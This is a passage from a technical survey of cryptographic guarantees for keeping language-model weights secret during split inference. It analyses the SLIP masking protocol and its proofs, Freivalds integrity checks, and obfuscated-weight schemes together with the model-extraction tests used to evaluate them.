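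$\kappa$ is usually 128 or 256, much larger than $\sigma$, because the attacker can work offline, with as many machines and as much time as money allows. A protocol that depends on both parameters fails with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}+\nu(\kappa)$.

The statistical definition has one bound for all attackers, but under the computational definition each attacker has its own negligible function, because a longer-running attack can always do better. In practice, designers choose $\kappa$ so that the best known attack's success probability stays below, say, $2^{-80}$. Escudero points out that this does not rule out a better, undiscovered attack.

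A computational guarantee can also expire, because an attacker can record the masked messages today and unmask them years later if someone finds a flaw in the generator. This is probably less serious for weights than for medical records, since models lose value quickly.

A protocol can thus have an information-theoretic proof and still give only computational secrecy on a real device, because the proof treats the masks as truly random while the device computes them from a seed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this for Talaria's prompts and define secrecy computationally, with a bound that depends on the seed's length and on how many masked values the cloud has seen.

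### What unlimited attackers make impossible

Whether information-theoretic security is possible depends on the number of parties and how many are dishonest. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) showed that $n$ parties can compute any function of their inputs without hardness assumptions. If everyone follows the protocol, no group of fewer than $n/2$ parties learns anything beyond the result. If some parties may cheat, the limit is $n/3$. Another group independently reached almost identical results at about the same time.

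Three parties can tolerate one that is curious, and four can tolerate one that cheats. Neither limit can be improved. If at least a third but fewer than half of the parties cheat, perfect security is impossible, but statistical security is still possible with a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message.

These results require parties who will not collude, which is sometimes realistic. In a 2008 auction of production contracts, Danish sugar-beet farmers did not want Danisco, the only buyer, to see their bids, so Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers ran the computation together. This three-party design suited the situation and allowed efficient information-theoretic tools such as secret sharing.

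The theorem gives no guarantee for two parties, because one dishonest party is already half of them. A short argument shows that perfect secrecy for both is impossible. Let Alice hold a bit $a$ and Bob a bit $b$, and suppose they want to learn $a\times b$ and nothing else. Each party's messages depend only on its own bit, its own random numbers and the conversation so far. The probability of a whole conversation $T$ is therefore the product $f_T(a)\,g_T(b)$.

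Suppose a conversation $T$ can happen when $a=1$ and $b=0$. Bob holds a 0, so the product is 0 whatever Alice has, and he must not learn her bit. Therefore $f_T(1)=f_T(0)$. Similarly, Alice must not learn Bob's bit when she holds a 0, so $g_T(0)=g_T(1)$. This makes $T$ just as likely when both bits are 1. If Alice holds a 1 and sees $T$, she cannot tell whether Bob has a 0 or a 1, so the protocol fails to give her the product.

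Escudero reports the stronger result that statistical secrecy is also impossible here in general, even when both parties follow the rules. Multiplying a server's weight by a client's activation is the same problem with larger numbers. This is why encrypted inference between a client and a server relies on hard mathematical problems.

The theorem does not rule out SLIP's offloading arrangement, because Charlie is assumed to be honest and David has no secret of his own. Charlie could run the whole model alone and send David the answer, which would be perfectly secret but would save no work.

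A client and a server can also escape it if somebody gives them suitable random data in advance. Let the two parties hold shares of the secrets $x$ and $y$, and let a helper give them shares of random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c=ab$. The parties reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$ to each other, which are one-time masked and show nothing. Then

$$xy=c+(x-a)\,b+(y-b)\,a+(x-a)(y-b),$$

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. Modulo 7, with $x=3$, $y=5$, $a=4$, $b=6$ and $c=3$, both revealed differences are 6, and the sum is $3+36+24+36=99$, which leaves 1. So does $3\times5=15$.

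The helper must not collude with either party. Without a helper, the two parties can produce the random data themselves under encryption, but the guarantee is then computational.

### What a complete claim has to name

A reader who knows the definitions can check a paper's wording against them. A complete claim names six things:

- The secret: weights, prompts or both. A proof for prompts does not carry over to weights.
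- The adversary: which party it controls, whether it follows the rules, and whether its computing power has a limit.
- The permitted leakage: everything the simulator receives, including facts such as the size of the model.
- The strength: perfect, statistical or computational, with the value of $\sigma$ or $\kappa$.
- The assumptions: hard problems, honest helpers, intact hardware, truly random masks.
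- The number of uses: how many queries, tokens or masked values the bound covers.

In SLIP-SEC, Jain and colleagues define security computationally, as the SLIP paper does. Their proof for an honest-but-curious David replaces each masked activation with a uniformly random vector. They call the result information-theoretically secure because the proof uses no cryptographic assumptions. That description is fair, since truly random masks give the masked activations exactly the same distribution as the random vectors, while the definition only requires the two to be hard to tell apart.

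Jain and colleagues' definition is looser than the textbook one, which requires a single simulator that works for all inputs, including Charlie's weights. Theirs fixes the model first and then requires a simulator for each input. Read literally, this would allow a simulator with Charlie's weights built in, which would prove nothing about the secrecy of the weights. The simulator in their proof only draws random numbers, so the looseness does not weaken their result.

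The guarantee is information-theoretic only for the messages. The theorem still depends on a safe decomposition, which is defined only against attackers that run in polynomial time. An attacker with unlimited computing power might get Charlie's weights from $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ and queries, regardless of the masks.

### Looser uses of "information-theoretic"

In Talaria, the client controls a confidential virtual machine for the steps that don't use weights, while the cloud's GPU multiplies by the weight matrix $W$. To remove its masks, the virtual machine needs the product $MW$ for a known matrix $M$ with fewer rows than $W$ has. Huang and colleagues argue that recovering $W$ from this product is "information-theoretically impossible" because infinitely many matrices would give the same product.

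Showing that a client cannot determine the weights with certainty is much weaker than showing zero leakage. If a client knows only that $w_1+2w_2=8$, the weights could be 2 and 3, 8 and 0, or infinitely many other pairs, but learning either weight would reveal the other. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the client could have 4,095 equations for each column and still be uncertain of the weights. No simulator could produce the product $MW$ without knowing something about $W$. The candidates also need not be equally plausible, for instance if the model started from a public one.

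The argument also omits part of the view. The virtual machine holds each layer's true input and, after removing the mask, its true output. These give more equations like those that defeat the plain split. Huang and colleagues treat the machine as an extension of the client, but restrict its software so that a curious client cannot use it to extract the model. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on those restrictions as well as on the algebra.

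Other papers use "information-theoretic" to describe a design rather than a theorem. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) applies the term to its way of dividing a model between an enclave and a GPU, which depends on how vulnerable each component is to extraction and how much computation it needs. The evidence is an experiment in which an attacker trains a surrogate model on the answers to queries. With the defences on, the surrogate's text scored below 0.12 on BLEU, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

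That experiment does not test the division, because an attacker who only sends queries gets the same answers wherever the weights are. The drop must come from the other defence in the test, which slightly randomises the model's outputs. The attacker's view is also unclear, because the abstract puts the non-linear layers inside the enclave while the paper's component list puts the activation functions on the GPU.

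*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), which releases obfuscated weights to the GPU, defines its adversary more carefully. The adversary sees everything outside the trusted hardware, knows the method and has up to 10% of the training data. The paper also uses black-box extraction as the baseline. But it aims for leakage that is "information-theoretically or computationally insufficient" to reverse the obfuscation, which doesn't specify how strong the guarantee should be.

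The method adds decoy weights that match the real ones in a few statistics, such as variance, which can defeat a test that uses those statistics. Perfect and statistical secrecy, however, must hold against every possible test, and computational secrecy against every efficient one.

Some precise guarantees are not perfect, statistical or computational secrecy. *SpliTEE* protects prompts with differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any observation can change when the secret changes. The limit is usually a small but non-negligible factor, so the guarantee allows some leakage by design, and this leakage adds up with use.

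### A nearly complete claim

Yang and colleagues come closest to naming all six things. Their algorithms let a client and a server compute linear layers with encryption and secret sharing. The adversary is honest but curious, has bounded computing power and controls either the client or the server. Matrix sizes, the architecture and the timing of messages are public. The proof assumes secure encryption and uniform masks. It doesn't cover masks that either side reuses in unrelated messages, or the non-linear steps, which need their own proofs.

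The client's input has only computational protection, because the server sees encryptions of it. The values the client decrypts are still masked, so by the proof no amount of computing power would reveal the weights. This is consistent with the two-party impossibility result, which rules out secrecy against unlimited computing power only for both sides at once.

The proof treats every mask as uniform over the whole modulus, but some of the paper's algorithms draw certain masks from only an eighth of it to avoid an extra exchange of messages. These smaller masks behave like masks without wrap-around, so they hide an activation only statistically, and only if it is far smaller than the mask's range. Activations may spread over half the modulus, and for two at opposite ends of that range, the possible masked values do not overlap. How much the client could learn about hidden activations, and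 through them about the weights, depends on how large real activations are compared with the modulus.

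## Checking a proof that needs no hardness assumption: the SLIP protocol

An owner who uses SLIP must choose which part of the weights to expose, and must then run the model together with the untrusted party without exposing the rest. Jain and colleagues prove, without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, that the protocol keeps the rest hidden during this joint computation. Nobody has proved that a safe choice of which weights to expose exists. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe decomposition, and support this mainly with experiments.

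The two papers come from the same group at Microsoft and date from August 2024 and October 2025. The later paper tightens the definitions and adds a check that catches an untrusted party who cheats. It relies on the earlier paper for all experiments.

### Choosing what to expose

The protocol works however the owner divides a matrix $W$ between Charlie, the trusted party, and David, the untrusted one. Refael and colleagues choose $W^{\mathcal{C}}$ and $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ by singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

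$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each piece, or singular component, is a column of numbers $u_j$ times a row of numbers $v_j^{\top}$, scaled by a number $\sigma_j$ called its singular value. Charlie keeps the $k$ components with the largest singular values, and David gets the sum of the others.

In the models that Refael and colleagues examined, the singular values of the important matrices fall off exponentially, so a few components account for much of what the matrix does. Those components also take little computation. Multiplying a vector by $k$ components of an $m \times n$ matrix takes about $k(m+n)$ multiplications, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $k=50$, Charlie does about 410,000. David's part can't be computed this way and takes 16.8 million.

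Only some matrices need splitting in this design. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B, and skipping blocks near the start or end of the stack damaged the models' output most. The most important matrices in a block vary by model, so Refael and colleagues suggest splitting all the matrices of a chosen block. They found that 50 components per matrix were enough. David gets the remaining blocks whole.

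### What the definitions require

Safety compares an attacker who has $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ and can query the model with an attacker who can only query it. To compare them, Jain and colleagues use a model's risk, its average loss on the task. A copy is an $\varepsilon$-approximation of the original if

$$\text{risk}(\text{copy})\le(1+\varepsilon)\cdot\text{risk}(\text{original}).$$

If the original's average loss is 2.0, a copy with a loss of 2.2 is a 0.1-approximation. The split is safe if, whenever some efficient attacker can build an $\varepsilon_1$-approximation from $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ and queries, another efficient attacker can build an $\varepsilon_2$-approximation from queries alone, with $\varepsilon_2\approx\varepsilon_1$. (The 2024 paper has $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $1+\varepsilon$, which would require the copy to be better than the original.)

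Neither paper specifies how close $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ must be. Suppose an attacker can get within 20% of the original's loss using queries alone, and within 5% using $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ as well. The definition does not determine whether this split is safe, so anyone who claims that a split is safe has to state how large a gap they allow.

The remaining definitions concern the protocol:

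- Correctness: if both parties follow the rules, the protocol gives the same output as the model.
- Security: from the input, the model's output and $W^{\mathcal{D}}$, a simulator can fake David's view well enough to fool any efficient test.
- Efficiency: Charlie does at most a small fraction of the work of running the whole model alone. Both papers suggest a tenth.
- $t$-integrity: if David cheats, Charlie accepts a wrong output with probability at most $t$.

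The efficiency definition counts only the computation Charlie does during the protocol. It leaves out preparing the masks, each of which requires a full multiplication by $W^{\mathcal{D}}$.

SLIP does not try to hide prompts, since David receives the input and the output.

### One layer in small numbers

Let all arithmetic be modulo 101, and let the layer have the weights

$$W^{\mathcal{D}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\mathcal{C}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

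The incoming activation is $a=(3,2)$, which Charlie knows and David must not learn. Charlie prepares a mask $r$ and a cancellation term $c=W^{\mathcal{D}}r$ before the run starts.

| Step | Party | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a mask | Charlie | $r$, uniformly at random | (50, 90) |
| Prepare the cancellation term | Charlie | $W^{\mathcal{D}}r$ | (28, 38) |
| Mask | Charlie | $a+r$ | (53, 92) |
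| Offload | David | $W^{\mathcal{D}}(a+r)$ | (35, 49) |
| Unmask | Charlie | $(35,49)-(28,38)$ | (7, 11) |
| Add the secret part | Charlie | $(7,11)+W^{\mathcal{C}}a$ | (19, 21) |
| Apply the non-linear function | Charlie | $\text{ReLU}(19,21)$ | (19, 21) |

The first entry of the cancellation term is $1\cdot50+2\cdot90=230$, and subtracting 202 leaves 28. Charlie's part of the product is $W^{\mathcal{C}}a=(12,10)$. Multiplying the full matrix $W$ by $(3,2)$ directly also gives $(19,21)$, so the masking has not changed the answer.

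Unmasking works because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so $W^{\mathcal{D}}(a+r)-W^{\mathcal{D}}r=W^{\mathcal{D}}a$. ReLU does not have this property, so Charlie has to apply it to the unmasked values. To start the next layer, Charlie masks $(19,21)$ with a new random vector and sends the result to David.

David sees $(53,92)$ and computes $(35,49)$ from it. If the activation had been $(40,7)$ and the mask $(13,85)$, he would have seen the same pair. For each of the 10,201 possible activations, exactly one mask would have produced what he saw, and Charlie was equally likely to draw any mask.

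A real system needs a much larger modulus, because the true entries of $W^{\mathcal{D}}a$ have to fit inside it, or they wrap around and Charlie gets a wrong result. With 8-bit weights and activations and 4,096 columns, an entry can reach about 66 million, well below the prime $2^{31}-1$ (about 2.1 billion). With 16-bit numbers, an entry can reach 4.4 trillion, so the owner needs a larger prime or coarser rounding. Refael and colleagues describe their method as having no loss of accuracy. This is true of the masking, which cancels exactly, but converting weights and activations to whole numbers beforehand can lose some accuracy.

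The modulus must also apply to the masked sum, as it does in the example. The masking theorem in the 2024 paper applies it there, but the paper's description of the implementation applies it only to the mask. Taken literally, that description means the masked sum doesn't wrap around, so the mask provides statistical secrecy at best. Anyone checking an implementation should compare this step with the theorem.

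### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 of Jain and colleagues states that, for a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers of the form $a_i=\sigma(W_ia_{i-1})$), the protocol is correct and secure against an honest-but-curious David for every input.

The protocol is correct because Charlie recovers $W^{\mathcal{D}}a$ exactly at each layer and adds $W^{\mathcal{C}}a$, so the last layer's output is the model's output.

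In the security proof, David's real view consists of the exposed weights, the masked activation for each layer, and the final output. The simulator produces the same list but replaces each masked activation with a vector of uniformly random numbers. It can do this without knowing Charlie's weights because it draws the random vectors itself and is given the exposed weights and the final output.

We still need to show that the two lists have the same distribution. Adding a uniform mask to any fixed vector, modulo $p$, gives a uniform vector, as the table of masked values modulo 7 showed. Charlie draws each layer's mask independently, so the masked vectors are jointly uniform and independent of the activations and the final output. Jain and colleagues state only that the messages are indistinguishable from random vectors. The 2024 paper's masking theorem proves the missing step for a single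 vector, and the independence of the masks extends it to the whole run.

This argument doesn't depend on David's computing power, so the theorem needs no hardness assumption. It does need every mask to be uniform and fresh. Refael and colleagues note that a real system would draw its masks from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. The secrecy of the messages would then be computational.

Charlie prepares no mask for the input layer and sends the input $x$ unmasked, because David already knows it.

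### What the theorem takes as given

Theorem 1 limits only what David learns from the messages, so $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ itself can still reveal weights. The theorem would hold even if Charlie kept a matrix of zeros and gave David all the weights, because the messages would still be uniformly random and the simulator receives $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ as part of what David may know. In the example modulo 101, the proof applies even though David can read two of the four weights of $W$ directly from his own matrix, since Charlie's part has zeros in those places.

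The 2024 proof reduces the protocol's security to the safety of the decomposition. Suppose David could build a good copy of the model by taking part in many runs. A simulator could then play Charlie's role, sending David random vectors and getting the final outputs by querying the model. David could not tell the difference, so he would build an equally good copy. But everything he used would come from $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ and queries. If the decomposition is safe, he could have built almost as good a copy from queries alone.

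Refael and colleagues conclude that an attacker who succeeds this way cannot exist. Their argument supports the slightly weaker claim that he does no better than an attacker who only sends queries. If a small network's answers reveal its weights, that second attacker does very well.

The two papers also differ in which layers are split. In the protocol of Jain and colleagues, Charlie and David split every layer, and Charlie masks every activation he sends after the input. The end-to-end protocol of 2024 splits only the critical layers and leaves the others to David. Charlie sends David the inputs to those other layers unmasked. Theorem 1 of the later paper covers the protocol in which every layer is split.

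Although language models are not multilayer perceptrons, Jain and colleagues describe their method as applicable to any layer that consists of a linear operation followed by a non-linear one. Many parts of a transformer fit this description, but attention also multiplies activations by other activations. Refael and colleagues give a separate two-step protocol for attention heads, which the formal proof in Jain and colleagues' later paper doesn't include. A claim that SLIP provably protects a transformer therefore needs an argument for attention as well.

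### Catching a David who cheats

A malicious David can send back something other than $W^{\mathcal{D}}(a+r)$. Without a check, Charlie would carry the error through the remaining layers and give David a final answer that no ordinary query could produce. The SEEK attack on encrypted inference recovered weights from answers that a client had altered in this way. So a protocol that hides weights from a cheating party must also protect the correctness of the computation.

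Jain and colleagues use a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Before the run, Charlie draws a secret random vector $z$ and computes $v=zW^{\mathcal{D}}$. When David returns a vector $y$, Charlie checks whether

$$z\cdot y=v\cdot(a+r).$$

If $y$ is the right product, both sides equal $zW^{\mathcal{D}}(a+r)$. In the example, $z=(2,7)$ gives $v=(23,11)$. With David's honest answer $(35,49)$, the left side is $2\cdot35+7\cdot49=413$, which is 9 modulo 101. The right side is $23\cdot53+11\cdot92=2231$, which is also 9 modulo 101. If David sends $(36,49)$ instead, the left side becomes 11, so Charlie aborts.

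For any wrong answer, exactly one in 101 choices of $z$ would let it pass. David doesn't know $z$, so his chance of passing with a wrong answer is $1/101$, whichever one he sends. With $k$ independent test vectors, his chance falls to $1/101^k$.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two test vectors, Charlie does about 16,000 multiplications during the run to check David's 16.8 million. Tramèr and Boneh had already combined random masks with a precomputed Freivalds check in Slalom, where the host machine knew the weights. When Slalom only verified the GPU's work and did not hide the input, MobileNet, a small image classifier, ran 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast as inside the enclave.

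David can try to cheat at any of the $L$ layers, so the total chance that a wrong output gets through is at most the sum of the chances at each layer:

$$\frac{L}{|\mathbb{F}|^{k}},$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the size of the modulus. For 32 layers and $p=2^{31}-1$, the bound is:

| Test vectors per layer | Chance that a wrong output gets through | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1 in 67 million | $2^{-26}$ |
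| $k=2$ | 1 in 144 quadrillion | $2^{-57}$ |

Cryptographers usually ask for $2^{-40}$ or better, which requires two test vectors at this modulus. The number of layers matters little. Refael and colleagues count 224 weight matrices in LLaMA2-7B, seven per block. Using 224 instead of 32 makes the bound seven times larger, but with two test vectors it is still well below $2^{-40}$.

Jain and colleagues' definition of $t$-integrity does not quite match this bound. It limits the probability that the output is wrong given that Charlie did not abort. If David cheats on every run, Charlie aborts almost every time and continues only when a wrong product passes the test. The output of a run that continues is then usually wrong, so no small $t$ satisfies the definition. The proof bounds the probability that Charlie accepts a wrong output over all runs, including those he aborts. The definition should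 have used this probability, since it is the useful one.

Jain and colleagues argue that the weights stay secret from a malicious David because Charlie's messages to him are still uniform noise even if he misbehaves. This covers the masked activations, but David also receives the final output, which is unmasked. The integrity check handles that output, because Charlie aborts before an altered result can affect an answer. David learns nothing from an abort, since he already knows whether he cheated. The paper does not construct a simulator for a malicious David, but one looks easy to build, because a simulator that knows $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ can check David's products and abort when they are wrong. The guarantee would be statistical rather than perfect, since a wrong product occasionally passes the check.

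### The evidence that the exposed part is harmless

The scheme's security now depends on $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ being of little use to an attacker. Refael and colleagues tested this claim on the language models GPT-2 Small, Microsoft's Phi-2 and LLaMA2-7B by measuring perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

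The first experiment removed the largest singular components from one matrix in one block and left the rest of the model intact. In each of the three models, removing fewer than ten components from a few types of matrix raised perplexity from around 10 into the thousands. These figures are averages over all the blocks of a model, and a few very sensitive blocks can make an average high, so the result does not show that every block has such components.

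They also skipped one, three, five or seven consecutive blocks altogether. Skipping early blocks severely degraded all three models, but skipping the last blocks did less harm.

The 2024 paper has a definition that turns such results into a score. For an attacker $A$ who starts from the exposed part, it takes the ratio

$$\kappa_A=\frac{\text{risk}(\text{original})}{\text{risk}(\text{the model that }A\text{ rebuilds})}.$$

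A ratio near 1 means that the exposed part is nearly as good as the whole model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a rise in perplexity from 10 to 1,000 triples the loss and gives a ratio of one third. But this ratio assumes an attacker who doesn't try to repair the model. The definition requires a low ratio for every efficient attacker, and a model that performs badly with a few components missing may still be easy to fix.

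Refael and colleagues therefore tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by training it further on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, for ten passes through the data. They used LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. The correction has the same mathematical form as the components that Charlie keeps (a sum of a few column-times-row products), so LoRA is a sensible choice for an attacker. The splits they tested offloaded between 92% and 97.5% to David. The training restored only part of the lost performance, and less of it when Charlie kept more.

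This is encouraging, but the safety definition compares two attackers who can both query the full model, whereas this experiment used a single attacker who trained on a public dataset. A direct test would give two attackers the same budget of queries, give only one of them $W^{\mathcal{D}}$, and compare how good a copy each one gets. The experiment also used only one model, one dataset and one training method. No number of such tests can prove that the split meets the definition for every efficient attacker, but more of them, run by people who want the split to fail, would make that more believable.

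Refael and colleagues proved that Charlie must withhold more than one component. The columns $u_j$ are all perpendicular to each other, as are the rows $v_j$. If David has all the components but one, only one direction is left for the missing column, so he can work it out. In a plane, for example, knowing one of two perpendicular directions gives you the other. The paper concludes that David could recover Charlie's entire part with a few queries.

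The appendix also gives a formula for the missing singular value, but it treats the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) as the sum of its singular values, when in general it is the sum of the eigenvalues. The one-component split is still insecure despite this mistake, because the main text gives a separate attack that uses queries.

For two or more withheld components, the appendix uses a count of the remaining unknowns to conclude that linear algebra cannot recover them. At most, this count shows that David cannot determine Charlie's part with certainty from the exposed matrix alone. It does not show how much he can learn, and it leaves out the queries he is free to make. The case for withholding 50 components therefore comes from the experiments.

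### The simulated speed

In their 2024 abstract, Refael and colleagues claim minimal impact on latency, the time a user waits for an answer. They calculated this and did not time a working system. They treated LLaMA2-7B as a plain stack of 224 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, and split 70 of them with 50 components each. They assumed a small GPU on the user's device, an Nvidia V100 in the cloud, a connection of 25 megabytes per second with a delay of 35 milliseconds, and an input of 32 tokens.

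| Part | Time in the 2024 estimate |
|---|---|
| Computation on the user's device | 150.3 ms |
| Computation in the cloud | 0.7 ms |
| Data transfer | 71.3 ms |
| Total | 222.3 ms |

By this estimate, the cloud does 3.7 billion operations, about 1.5% of the device's 240.5 billion. That easily meets the definition of efficiency, as long as preparing the masks does not count.

The transfer time, however, doesn't follow from the paper's formula. The formula counts two transfers for each split matrix and one for the input, 141 in all. Each transfer carries 4,096 numbers for each of 32 tokens, for a total of 18.5 million numbers. The paper's results give 1.85 million, a tenth of that. At four bytes per number, sending all 18.5 million would take about three seconds over the assumed connection.

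The formula also adds the network delay only once, although Charlie and David must exchange messages at every split matrix. If the exchanges happen one after another, as the paper assumes for all its phases, 70 delays of 35 milliseconds add about 2.5 seconds. The total for the 32-token input would then be about 5.5 seconds instead of 0.2 seconds. Each later token would need far less data but just as many exchanges, so a user would wait at least 2.5 seconds for it. Running some exchanges in parallel, as attention allows, would shorten the wait.

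These objections apply when Charlie is a distant server. If Charlie is a trusted execution environment in the same device, the network delay disappears, and the enclave's speed in doing its part of the computation becomes the limit. Refael and colleagues advise splitting only a few critical layers when users need answers in real time, and list measuring latency in practical implementations as future work.

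### Later tests and criticism

No outside team seems to have published a test of SLIP's own split. The published criticism is brief or concerns related designs.

*LoREnc* (2026), a competing method that protects models entirely on the user's device, objects that SLIP exposes transformed weights and needs a secure resource during every inference. The need for a secure resource is a real drawback, as the latency figures show. The description of exposed weights fits $W^{\mathcal{D}}$, but *LoREnc* gives it in a survey of related work and does not test whether those weights help an attacker.

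Saini and colleagues place SLIP in a family of systems that mask the data in the trusted part, offload the multiplication and then remove the mask. They broke several systems that build their masks from a small fixed stock prepared in advance, attacking secrecy in TransLinkGuard and integrity checks in Soter and TSQP. Their results do not contradict Theorem 1, which assumes a fresh uniform mask every time.

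*TEESlice* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about splitting a model after training it on private data. It examined systems that keep part of such a model in a trusted execution environment and leave the rest outside. Attackers who started from a public model could recover private information from the exposed weights. *TEESlice* attributes this to training before splitting. Training changes all the weights, so any weights exposed afterwards carry some of what the model learned. Its own design avoids the problem by never training the offloaded weights on private data.

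SLIP also splits a model after training. The finding is most relevant to an owner who fine-tunes a public model, since the attacker can start from the same model. It is less relevant to a company that trains from scratch and publishes nothing similar, which is the case the SLIP papers mainly cover. The attacker in the Phi-2 fine-tuning test had no related public model, so that experiment does not address the question.

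Earlier research proposed protecting only the output layer of small networks. Huang, Li and colleagues found in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2025) that this partition also fails to protect large language models effectively, because attackers can distill the model through queries. The result doesn't transfer directly to SLIP, which spreads its secret over many matrices rather than one layer, but it shows that a partition that looks reasonable on small models needs testing on the models it is meant for.

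### What the authors leave out of the proof

Jain and colleagues list weaknesses in the communication network, along with side-channel attacks and weak randomness, as threats that a real deployment would still have to address. The protocol's definition assumes a channel that always delivers messages and never alters them. The integrity check would catch a product altered on its way back to Charlie, with the same small chance of error as for a cheating David, but it does not stop an outsider from impersonating one of the parties or blocking their messages. Jain and colleagues recommend SLIP as an addition to trusted and confidential hardware, not a replacement for it.

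## Checking weights that are handed over in disguised form

SLIP keeps part of the weights on the trusted side and gives the untrusted party the rest unmodified. A larger family of designs hands over all the weights in disguise. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the user's device obfuscates each weight matrix $W$ and gives the result, $\widetilde{W}$, to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the activations by $\widetilde{W}$, and the TEE then recovers the result $W$ would have given. *ShadowNet* (2020) was an early example for image classifiers. The GPU ran transformed filters, the TEE restored the outputs, and random masks hid the activations between layers.

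The matrix from the SLIP example, with rows $(5,2)$ and $(3,6)$, shows how cheap the correction can be. For the activation $a=(3,2)$ the right answer is $(19,21)$. The TEE picks a secret vector $v=(8,8)$. It doubles the first row and adds $v$ once, then triples the second row and adds $v$ twice:

$$2(5,2)+(8,8)=(18,12),\qquad 3(3,6)+2(8,8)=(25,34).$$

The GPU receives these rows in swapped order, multiplies them by $a$ and returns 143 and 78. The TEE computes only one dot product, $v\cdot a=40$, and uses it to find $(78-40)/2=19$ and $(143-80)/3=21$. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, this correction takes about 2,300 multiplications and divisions, while the full product takes about 590,000 multiplications.

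The GPU never receives $(5,2)$ or $(3,6)$. Whether an attacker can work them out from the disguised rows depends on the disguise and on what else the attacker knows.

### Why the strongest mask saves nothing

The safest disguise would add an independent random number to every weight, so that $\widetilde{W}=W+R$. If the arithmetic is modular and $R$ is uniform, the one-time-mask argument applies and $\widetilde{W}$ reveals nothing about $W$. The GPU then returns $Wa+Ra$, and the TEE has to subtract $Ra$. But $R$ is as large as $W$ and has no pattern, so computing $Ra$ takes as many multiplications as computing $Wa$. Zhou and colleagues call this construction self-defeating because offloading the layer saves the TEE no multiplications.

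SLIP avoids the problem because it masks the activation, so Charlie can prepare the correction before any user arrives. When the mask is on the weights, computing the correction means multiplying the mask by an activation that doesn't exist until someone sends a query. According to Zhou and colleagues, *ShadowNet* uses a dense mask on the weights but reduces the compute needed for the correction by exposing some information about the mask to the GPU, and that information helps an attacker.

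Practical designs therefore use a disguise with a pattern, so that undoing it is cheap. Zhou and colleagues showed that the published ones come down to four building blocks:

| Disguise | What the TEE does to the weights | How it corrects the output | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the rows | Puts the outputs back in order | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling | Multiplies rows by secret numbers | Divides the outputs | Soter, TSQP |
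| Sparse mask | Changes a small share of the entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask | Adds multiples of a few shared vectors to all the rows | Computes one product per shared vector | LoRO |

ArrowCloak combines scaling, a low-rank mask and a permutation, as in the example above.

None of these has a secrecy proof like the one for the one-time mask. That proof requires every possible $\widetilde{W}$ to be equally likely whatever $W$ is, but a shuffled matrix contains the same numbers as the original. An attacker can also look for the pattern that makes a mask quick to remove.

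A system with a small operation count can still be slow. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT-Base, a small language model, took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak. The GPU needed about 6 milliseconds, and nearly all of the total was spent disguising, transferring and correcting numbers. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave and passed data through sockets, so a careful implementation should be much faster.

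### Security as a game about accuracy

Since they have no proof, researchers state security as a game. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the attacker knows how the scheme works, records up to $T$ disguised copies of the weights and has up to $B$ labelled examples of the task. The attacker may run any polynomial-time computation and then hands in a surrogate model. The attacker wins if

$$\text{Acc}(\text{surrogate})\ \ge\ \text{Acc}(\text{original})-\delta.$$

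Zhou and colleagues set $\delta=0.05$ for classification tasks, so a surrogate that scores within five percentage points of the original counts as a theft.

Designers usually aim instead for what they call black-box level, where the surrogate is no more accurate than one the attacker could have trained without the disguised weights. This is closer to SLIP's idea of a safe decomposition. The game's condition doesn't include that baseline, so if anyone can train a model within four points of the owner's, the owner loses the game before handing over any weights.

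Both versions depend on how good the comparison attacker is. Zhou and colleagues' black-box attacker fine-tunes a public model on 1% of the training data. For SST-2, a task of sorting sentences into positive and negative, that is about 670 sentences. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51% after this training, which is about chance. The low score probably reflects a weak training run more than the limit of what a model can learn from 670 sentences. The 1% budget is also the experimenters' choice. Someone who owns the device can query the model as often as the hardware allows, and if the baseline were trained on more data, having the weights would add less.

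As with the fine-tuning test of SLIP's split, an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody has built. Zhou and colleagues first tested six kinds of obfuscated weights by fine-tuning surrogate models directly from them. The surrogates averaged about 40% accuracy, well below the black-box attacker's 62.5%, so all six disguises looked excellent. An attack that took account of how the disguises work then reached about 90% from the same weights.

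If an attack scores below black-box level, readers should be suspicious of the attack, because a sensible attacker would ignore disguised weights that made the results worse. Zheng and colleagues report that their decoy scheme for image models reduces the best model-stealing attacks to random guessing. This shows that the disguised weights misled those attacks, but it leaves open how well an attack designed for the decoys would do. A failed attack still rules out one cause of leakage for the models and budgets tested.

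### What a public base model gives away

Most of these tests concern an owner who takes a public model and fine-tunes it on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker who knows the public model needs to recover only the difference.

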